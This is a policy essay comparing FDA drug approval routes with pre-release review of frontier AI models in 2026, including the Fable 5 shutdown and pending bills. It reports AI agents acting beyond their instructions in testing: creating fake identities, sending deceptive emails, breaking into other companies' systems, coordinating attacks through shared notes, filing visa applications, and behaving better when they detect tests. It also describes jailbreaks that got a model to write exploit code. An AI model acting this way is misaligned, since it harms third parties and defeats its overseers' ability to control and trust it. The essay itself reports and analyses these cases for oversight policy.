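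In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug, and to set conditions such as enrolment targets and a completion date. The same law requires companies to report on progress about every 180 days and gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing the drug if a company falls short.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 counts a trial as "under way" if it has a realistic completion date, enough progress and planning to suggest it will finish on time, and patients already enrolling. The agency generally intends to require this. If patients seem likely to drop out once they can get the drug elsewhere, it may require the trial to be fully enrolled before approval. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases and for treatments that researchers can test only during a future outbreak.

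A company can meet the requirement with a single trial. It enrols patients in a long study of survival, seeks accelerated approval based on early surrogate results, and continues the study to collect the survival data.

Another solution is to run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who cannot yet get the drug outside the trial. But this may not show whether the drug works for its original use. Liu and colleagues found that 30 of the 48 converted drugs had a different approved use after conversion, often for earlier treatment of the same cancer. If such a trial fails, doctors still do not know whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

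The FDA has also said that it would not grant accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial were not feasible, RAPS reported. This prevents a company from gaining approval by promising a trial that nobody could carry out.

The FDA's guidance on whether confirmatory trials are under way was still a draft in May 2026, according to the agency's website. Withdrawals have continued. In June 2026 the cancer drug Tazverik lost both its approved uses after its confirmatory trial found a safety problem, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. The reform will probably help, because earlier drugs whose confirmatory trials began before approval got a final answer sooner. But it is too early to measure the effect, because confirmation takes about three years for cancer drugs and the first ones approved under the new law are only now reaching that point.

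### Who gains and who loses

For a patient with months to live and no other treatment, a three-year wait for better evidence has the same effect as refusing the drug. Some of these patients gain a great deal from early access. For example, imatinib received accelerated approval for a form of leukaemia and greatly improved the outlook for people with that disease. However, some patients say in surveys that they would rather wait until they know that a drug prolongs life.

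Naci and colleagues tried to add up the gains and losses from 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2020. They used insurance claims to estimate how many Medicare patients took the drugs for these uses between accelerated approval and the final decision. They then used trial results to estimate how much longer these patients lived than they would have on the older treatment.

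About 179,000 patients gained some 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months each, but the benefit was uneven. Patients gained no time from 41 of the 90 uses and lost time from four. Only ten uses added half a year or more per patient. Three uses, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of all the years gained.

Seventeen per cent of patients took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That is well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that Americans commonly treat as good value.

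The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The model counted no benefit from a drug if nobody had measured survival, but it included apparent gains that could have been due to chance. It also left out quality of life and the harm from side effects. An industry-sponsored study estimated a gain of 263,000 years of life in the United States, though it excluded 47 per cent of the eligible uses. Even on the more cautious figures, early access did considerable good, and some patients would have lost years of life if a regulator had abolished it.

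### When the bargain is sound

Judging by the same figures, regulators should require a surrogate to have a record of predicting what matters to patients, from trials that measured both. This would probably keep most of the benefit with less of the harm, but it would exclude some drugs that work, especially for rare diseases where such trials do not exist. For those diseases, a regulator could still accept a weaker surrogate if it required a larger effect or a quicker confirmatory trial.

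The follow-up also has to happen soon. Of the six breast cancer drug uses that Naci and colleagues studied, the three that prolonged survival spent an average of 16 months in the early-access period, compared with 36 months for the three that did not. As a result, most patients who got early access took a drug that did not help them live longer. A faster trial would get an ineffective drug off the market sooner without taking an effective one away from anyone.

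Financial incentives could help here. Naci and colleagues note that a cancer drug's price does not rise when a trial proves that it prolongs life, so companies have little financial reason to run one. They suggest that Medicare pay less for a drug until a trial provides that proof.

Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw the product. The EU's yearly renewal makes this easier, because regulators can decline to renew an authorisation instead of holding a hearing like Makena's. After the EMA recommended against renewal, belantamab mafodotin, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, lost its conditional authorisation in December 2023, about three years after it was first authorised.

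Withdrawing an approval protects only future patients, and not always all of them. Treatment guidelines sometimes don't mention that a drug has lost an approval, and some drugs withdrawn in the United States remain on sale in other countries. A drug does run out unless the company makes more, but people could keep running downloaded copies of an AI model, so a conditional licence would be of little use once they had those copies.

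## How frontier AI models are checked before release in 2026

American AI developers do not need a licence to release a frontier model. They test their own models and bring in outside testers. Since the summer of 2026, they can also choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. But in June, the government used export controls to force a model off the market three days after its launch.

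### What reviewers look for

Pre-release evaluation starts with the harm a model could cause if misused or acting by itself. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, shows which dangers worry legislators most. An earlier version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone develop a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

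To test hacking ability, evaluators give the model some software and see whether it can find a flaw and write code that exploits it. In biology, they test whether the model gives a would-be attacker dangerous help that is hard to find elsewhere. To test autonomous action, they give the model tools and a long task and check whether it stays within its instructions.

Evaluators sometimes switch off safeguards for these tests to measure everything a model can do, including things it would normally refuse, which makes the testing itself risky. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave two models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6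 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building new network controls.

In another case, a testing company called Irregular misconfigured an evaluation, which gave a Meta model internet access. The model then broke into another company's systems. A safe test environment takes time to build, and an agency that hurried this step to meet a deadline could cause the kind of harm it was trying to prevent.

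Behavioural tests examine what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it deceives its developer or works around restrictions. These results are harder to trust because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Safeguards need their own tests, since a model that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A jailbreak, or technique for getting past safeguards, does little damage if it unlocks only those requests. One that unlocks a specific harmful behaviour is worse, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole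 class of harmful behaviours, is the most serious.

The industry has no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

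Without such a scale, two reviewers can look at the same jailbreak and disagree about whether the model is fit for release.

Reviewers can also examine the developer, including how it protects the model's files, because someone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan covering how they assess catastrophic risks, protect the files, respond to incidents and decide when to use a model internally. An independent auditor would check their compliance every year.

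### How long outside testers get

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This total doesn't show how long any one group had. If it was 3,000 hours, for instance, 25 people working full-time could have done the testing in three weeks.

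None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which is encouraging but shows only that one is hard to find with that much effort. Anthropic said someone would probably find one eventually, and experts were still looking three weeks after the launch. Unlike a drug trial, which ends when researchers have followed the planned number of patients for the planned time, a search for jailbreaks has no such end point, so the testers' deadline partly determines how much they find.

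The safeguards were probably also changing while outsiders tested them. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Any late improvement would have had less outside testing than the earlier safeguards.

Developers release new models frequently. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models including versions 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 of its own Opus model and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. By July, the UK institute was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer released a major model every three months, a 30-day review would take up a third of the time between releases. If five developers did so, a single agency would have to start a new review about every 18 days, before finishing the previous one.

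### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. They also had to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a particular model qualifies. Developers can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.

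A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for the trusted-partner stage, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. If that stage lasted a month, the general release would come up to two months after the government first received the model.

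The 30-day limit looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of the biological information it could provide would not qualify.

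The order expressly gives officials no authority to create a mandatory licence. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, point out that a company that declines to take part could be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or wants to become a trusted partner. They advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans.

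### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so public information about it comes from press reports and unnamed sources.

Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). Officials from several agencies review the model, keeping it in a high-security environment and logging access to it. The company's own employees may have only limited access during the review.

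Limiting employees' access would be a significant step, because a model can cause harm before its release. OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to agents involved in testing an unreleased model. In early May the agents had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and they later shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. A government review just before launch would have come too late to stop the break-in.

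The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Because nobody can recall downloaded copies, checking before release matters most for these models, which include powerful ones from Chinese developers. Some smaller American developers also object because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, urged Trump to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the further problem that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the agency makes a technical mistake, no qualified outsider is in a position to notice. The federation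 recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. It accepts that this would take extra time.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions and some questions might help an attacker. But these reasons do not apply to the definitions, the timetable or the rules for choosing trusted partners. The FDA publishes its criteria for priority review and breakthrough designation, so a company can at least work out whether its drug might qualify.

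### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the framework was ready. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and, on 12 June, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

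Anthropic says that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It also says that it repeated the exploit test with eight other models, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, and that all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to protect anyone, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers could check its claim by running the same test.

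The company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, evaluated the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

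The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but officials and the company had not agreed in advance on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. The 2 June order's ban on mandatory licensing offered no protection, because the government acted under separate export-control powers.

After the episode, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also offered the evaluators a large amount of computing power for their tests and staff to work alongside them. This would help an agency short of staff or computing power, but the agency would then rely on the company it was checking. The FDA's industry fees raised a similar worry. However, every drug applicant has to pay those fees, whereas Anthropic's help is voluntary and the company could presumably withdraw it during a dispute.

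### The September accord and the SI Force

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to put strong internal controls in place and have an independent auditor check that these controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board will read the auditors' reports. The companies also promised to work to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

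Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

He also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

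The task force has made one demand that it calls mandatory. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The task force responded that all AI companies must disclose such incidents and fix the problems, but its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

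In early December the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
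| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance |

These pledges remain voluntary, and the accord's auditors have no deadline. They will examine a company's controls in general, which they could do between launches without delaying any particular model. Their work does not replace testing the model itself.

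### What the bills would change

Three bills would write pre-release checks into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests | Power to block | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Government officials | None under the order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
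| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Tests before internal use and before release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Ongoing assessment and temporary emergency orders (earlier version) |

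The bills differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence, so a developer could not release a model until the government approved it. A backlog at the regulator would delay every developer, as it delayed drug companies in the 1980s. The regulator would need either enough staff from the start or an enforceable target date for its decisions.

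By contrast, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, at least in its earlier version, would let a restriction on a model lapse if officials did nothing. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to their records at all times. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and a final order could be renewed only with a new finding.

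In the Fable 5 dispute, that version would have required the government to state the reasons for its order and the conditions for lifting it, and to justify the order at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. The government could not have used other powers to restrict the model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak fell far short of that standard. The standard is so high, however, that officials might be unable to act against a serious but uncertain danger.

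The bill's original definition of a frontier model covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law.

The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the earlier version, does not override stronger state laws.

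The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the developer used it internally, early enough to help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

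Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. But an agency needs time to place skilled evaluators inside several companies, just as the FDA needed time to train its new reviewers in the 1990s.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one.

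The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Act sets no review deadline like those for drug regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release on a voluntary basis, though Levi and colleagues consider the government's role more firmly established there than in the United States.

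### Informal pressure or a law

Some opponents of licensing think the United States already has it in practice. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. Hashim and colleagues, who favour stronger regulation, say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration does now.

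The Fable 5 case is the strongest evidence for this view. A developer that has seen the government shut down a rival's model has good reason to volunteer its next one for review, whatever the order says about licensing. But the developer cannot know what standard officials will apply or how to appeal. A statute would not necessarily regulate developers more than this, and it would give them some protection.

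Even while objecting to the order against Fable 5, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It later called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the voluntary accord in September but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Anthropic may benefit from such regulation, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The earlier FRONTIER Act partly offsets this advantage by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI.

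Trahan objects to who does the reviewing. She wants a civilian agency that the public can question, not one "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA probably has more expertise in hacking than any civilian agency, so a civilian reviewer would still need its help, but the civilian reviewer could keep the final decision.

One advantage of a voluntary system is that officials can change it in weeks as they learn how to test models, while Congress renews the FDA's deadlines only every five years. But a law could set out the right to reasons for a decision, the power to block a release and the appeal process, and let the regulator update the tests.

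### Where the time goes in an AI review

An AI review includes the same kinds of work as a drug review, but in different proportions, and several stages overlap. The table uses Fable 5 as the example because its dates are public.

| Part of a drug's timeline | Equivalent for an AI model | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | Tests by the developer and outsiders | Thousands of hours on safeguards alone, in the weeks before launch |
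| Preparing the file | Finishing the safeguards, writing up results and setting up secure access | Twice the usual safeguards staff by the final month |
| Waiting | Waiting for a designation or for free evaluators | Not public |
| Active assessment | Government testing, now up to 30 days | Part of the same weeks before launch |
| Answering questions | Reproducing and explaining a reported jailbreak | Part of the 18 days under export controls |
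| Repeat rounds | Fixing the fault and testing again | The rest of the 18 days |

The FDA mostly assesses evidence that a company has spent years producing. Government AI evaluators run many of the tests themselves, so they have to both produce and judge evidence within the 30 days. If setting up a secure environment takes the first week, they have about three weeks left. Developers could help by submitting their own results beforehand, but evaluators would still need time with the model to check them.

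Queue time is the hardest part to measure. The 30-day limit applies to the government's access, so it doesn't necessarily include any earlier wait for the NSA to designate the model. An agency could meet the limit every time and still keep developers waiting for a slot. The FDA's goal dates for new drugs similarly exclude the 60-day filing check.

The limit also leaves little time for a second round of testing. Anthropic and the government took 18 days to settle the Fable 5 dispute, including the time to build and test a new classifier. If evaluators found a similar fault on day 25 of a 30-day review, the developer would have five days left before its planned release. It would have to postpone the launch or release the model with a fix that nobody outside the company had properly tested.

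## How far a frontier model resembles a drug

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process for releasing AI models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, but in October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026).

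People who compare frontier models to drugs usually want a regulator that can refuse a product, as the FDA can. Borrowing the FDA's faster review routes needs a separate argument.

### The argument for borrowing

The argument has four premises:

1. Much of the time a review takes goes on waiting, or on doing the work in a poor order, rather than on examining evidence.
2. Some expedited routes recover that time without lowering the evidence requirement.
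3. Reviews of AI models contain similar slack.
4. The features that recover the time also work outside medicine.

If all four are true, an AI regulator could copy those features and decide sooner without checking less.

Drug history can test only the first two. Waiting clearly took up much of an American review in the 1980s, and the European Commission's final decision still adds weeks or months. The evidence is weaker for a modern FDA review, because nobody outside the agency knows how much of Ozempic's 366-day review was spent in a queue. Priority review and rolling review don't change the evidence requirement, and the early start on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine probably saved one to two months. The main doubt is whether reviewers work as carefully when a deadline is close, since drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

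Studies of drugs cannot show that AI reviews contain idle time. Showing this would require records of when the government received each model, when testing began, and when testers were waiting for the developer or for computing power. The US government publishes none of these records, and its 30-day limit sets only the maximum length of a review. If evaluators already work on a model for all 30 days, there is no waiting time to remove.

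The best evidence from outside medicine comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a manufacturer agree on the safety requirements for a new aircraft, and on the tests for each, partly while the manufacturer is still building prototypes. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which proposes licensing AI on the FAA's model, counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the time of writing. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit for that record, and it doesn't show how much time the FAA and manufacturers save by starting this work during prototyping. The FAA's process can also fail badly. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the agency to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX. Boeing also hid what it knew about unsafe systems, and later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

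Even if all four premises are true, the argument assumes that an AI regulator has something definite to check.

### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine that assumption most closely. Carpenter, a political scientist, led the research on FDA deadlines. The paper defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator decides from the results whether the company may go ahead.

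An approval system needs both mandatory tests and a regulator with a veto. Without the veto, a company can sell its product whatever the tests show, and without mandatory tests, the regulator has little to base a decision on. Together they lead companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than their own. Companies also have a reason to behave well, since they will soon need approval for their next product.

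Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this work for drugs. The table compares them with frontier AI.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | A molecule | A model that developers and users can keep changing |
| Known companies | Sponsors with staff who deal with the regulator | A few well-known developers, and many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure risk | Mostly known harms, with estimated probabilities | Harms without probabilities, and some that nobody has imagined |
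| Visible testing | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Tests that mostly take place inside the company |
| Visible development | Hard to hide, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments | Large training runs need conspicuous amounts of computing power; smaller or foreign ones may escape notice |
| Supporting institutions | Medical professions, insurers and courts | Still at an early stage |

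Researchers can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took a drug because each received the same molecule. Two copies of an AI model, however, may behave differently once a company has trained one of them further or connected it to new tools, so an accident with one copy is uncertain evidence about the other.

AI's harms are also harder to measure than a drug's. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so they know how to detect it and how often it leads to a transplant or death. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a worse kind of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think the uncertainty about AI may be worse still, because nobody can list all the possible events. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, covers only the attacks the testers think of. Before the 2008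 crisis, financial stress tests similarly left out a severe enough fall in house prices.

A model's risks also spread further than a drug's. A drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a model can help one user attack millions of people who have never used it. A country with strict rules remains exposed to models from countries with lax ones, so international agreement matters more than it does for drugs. Someone could also steal and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf.

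Enforcement is difficult even for drugs. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the two most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the tests and restrictions and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic harm. Governments have gained much more access to models since 2024, which helps with enforcement, but they cannot learn from access alone which results should worry them.

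The paper does not rule out approval regulation for AI. Drug approval developed in stages. Under a 1906 law, the government could act against most drugs only once they were on sale. In 1938 Congress required a safety review before sale, and in 1962 it added proof of effectiveness. Each change drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators could likewise start by requiring companies to register models and report test results and accidents, then add a veto once they know what to test for. Countries could also learn from each other. Europe long had looser drug standards than the United States, but moved towards the American ones.

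Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this gradual approach, the first severe accident may be hard to recover from. The 1938 law followed more than 100 deaths from a single poisonous medicine. An AI accident that prompted a similar law might kill far more people.

### No agreed measure of "safe enough"

Novo Nordisk asked the FDA to approve Ozempic for type 2 diabetes. The agency knew which patients the trials should enrol and what the trials should measure, and it could weigh the benefit against side effects such as eye complications. It was reasonable to set a date for answering such a definite question.

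A general-purpose model has no such stated use. The same model may tutor a child, draft a contract and search a bank's software for flaws, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about the others. There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk. Salvador notes that for commercial space launches, the FAA caps the expected number of casualties from the main hazards at 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody can reliably calculate the expected number of casualties for a frontier model.

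Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that nobody knows what made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), written by people who want much stricter rules, also objects that there is "no common measuring stick" and proposes that government agencies and national laboratories publish one within six months. It would sort models into hazard levels, as regulators already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set the safeguards for each. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release.

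A regulator would need to measure a frontier model's benefits as well as its dangers. The FDA approves some very toxic cancer drugs because they help patients enough to justify the harm. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, which summarises a discussion among experts on drugs, law and AI, points out that there is no agreement on what counts as effectiveness for an AI system. Without that agreement, a regulator can't say whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

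The missing standard is a particular problem for a fast route. A faster drug review still uses the same finished trials, whereas government AI evaluators produce much of their evidence during the review. If they test at a steady pace, cutting a 30-day review to 20 days removes a third of that evidence. Unless the regulator has decided beforehand which tests are enough, nobody can tell whether a faster review has saved waiting time or skipped part of the examination.

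Cybersecurity comes closest to having a standard. As Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues, a model either exploits a real software flaw or it doesn't, which is much easier to settle than whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The June order uses tests of this kind to decide which models qualify for review. Deciding which models are fit for release is harder, because officials must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much it mattered that the model had written a working exploit.

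Salvador suggests that a regulator might manage without exact probabilities. It could rule out clearly unacceptable risks and require developers to make the rest as low as reasonably practicable. That is workable but leaves a lot to the judgement of officials, who may be working against a deadline.

### Building on the FDA

Salvador's main solution to the missing standard is to write one for each model. A developer planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would report its plan to a new federal agency. Before training, the developer would apply for permission, describing the model, the training schedule, the abilities it expected at each checkpoint, and its safety and security measures.

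During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a certification basis (a list of every requirement the model must meet) and on the tests for each requirement. The developer would run the tests, and the agency would repeat a sample of them, preferably without revealing which. If the model passed, the agency would set conditions for its release and continue to inspect the company.

The FAA writes such lists in great detail. One item requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent during part of its take-off. The agency also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft. An AI regulator could likewise add special conditions for a model with a new ability.

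Salvador grades twelve obstacles to the scheme and rates five of them "deep", meaning that it cannot succeed without much more work:

- writing a complete list of requirements
- showing that a model meets them
- preventing companies from secretly using unapproved models
- keeping the computing threshold up to date
- avoiding delays that cost the United States its lead in AI

The first two are the core of the scheme. Aviation officials can write a good list because they have decades of experience of how aircraft fail. A long list for AI might look complete but omit the most important danger. A model might also behave differently under test, like the 11 million cars that Volkswagen fitted with devices that reduced emissions only in the laboratory. The timetable is also a problem because Salvador assumed that developers release a new generation every one or two years, not every few months.

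Even so, an incomplete published list would be better than the current unpublished framework. Developers could prepare for it, outsiders could point out what was missing, and the agency could reuse most of it for the next model.

AI Now's experts value the FDA especially for the information it produces. The agency makes companies carry out and document research they might otherwise never do, and over the decades this research has taught doctors and scientists how drugs work. An AI regulator could require similar records before anyone had agreed on a standard for releasing models, and the records would help regulators write one. The American AI review loses much of this benefit because its tests are classified and its rules are unpublished.

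The experts doubted that the FDA's methods suit general-purpose models. They thought the methods better suited particular applications, such as a system for reading X-rays, where a regulator can check whether the product works. But someone can use a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack without an approved application, so checks on applications would miss some of the worst dangers. The AI Now Institute also warns that licensing could become "check-box certification", with companies completing the paperwork and regulators neglecting the powers they already have.

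### The case against an FDA for AI

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson attacked the idea in 2023 as a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". A sequel, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, is mostly about the harm caused by delay. The heart drug propranolol reached American patients three years after it reached Europeans, and the essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials are blamed when an approved drug does harm, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting. Delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and much of the economy at once.

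The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model stays current. But most of a drug's development time goes on research and trials rather than review. A 30-day review would take up 7 to 10 per cent of a model's useful life. Users would still have the previous model during the review, so they would go without the improvement for only a month. That delay could matter a great deal to a hospital under cyberattack.

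The point about blame is harder to answer, because officials licensing AI would have the same reason to be too cautious. But it is also a good argument for borrowing from the FDA's faster routes. The FDA's decisions sped up after Congress introduced goal dates, which made delay visible.

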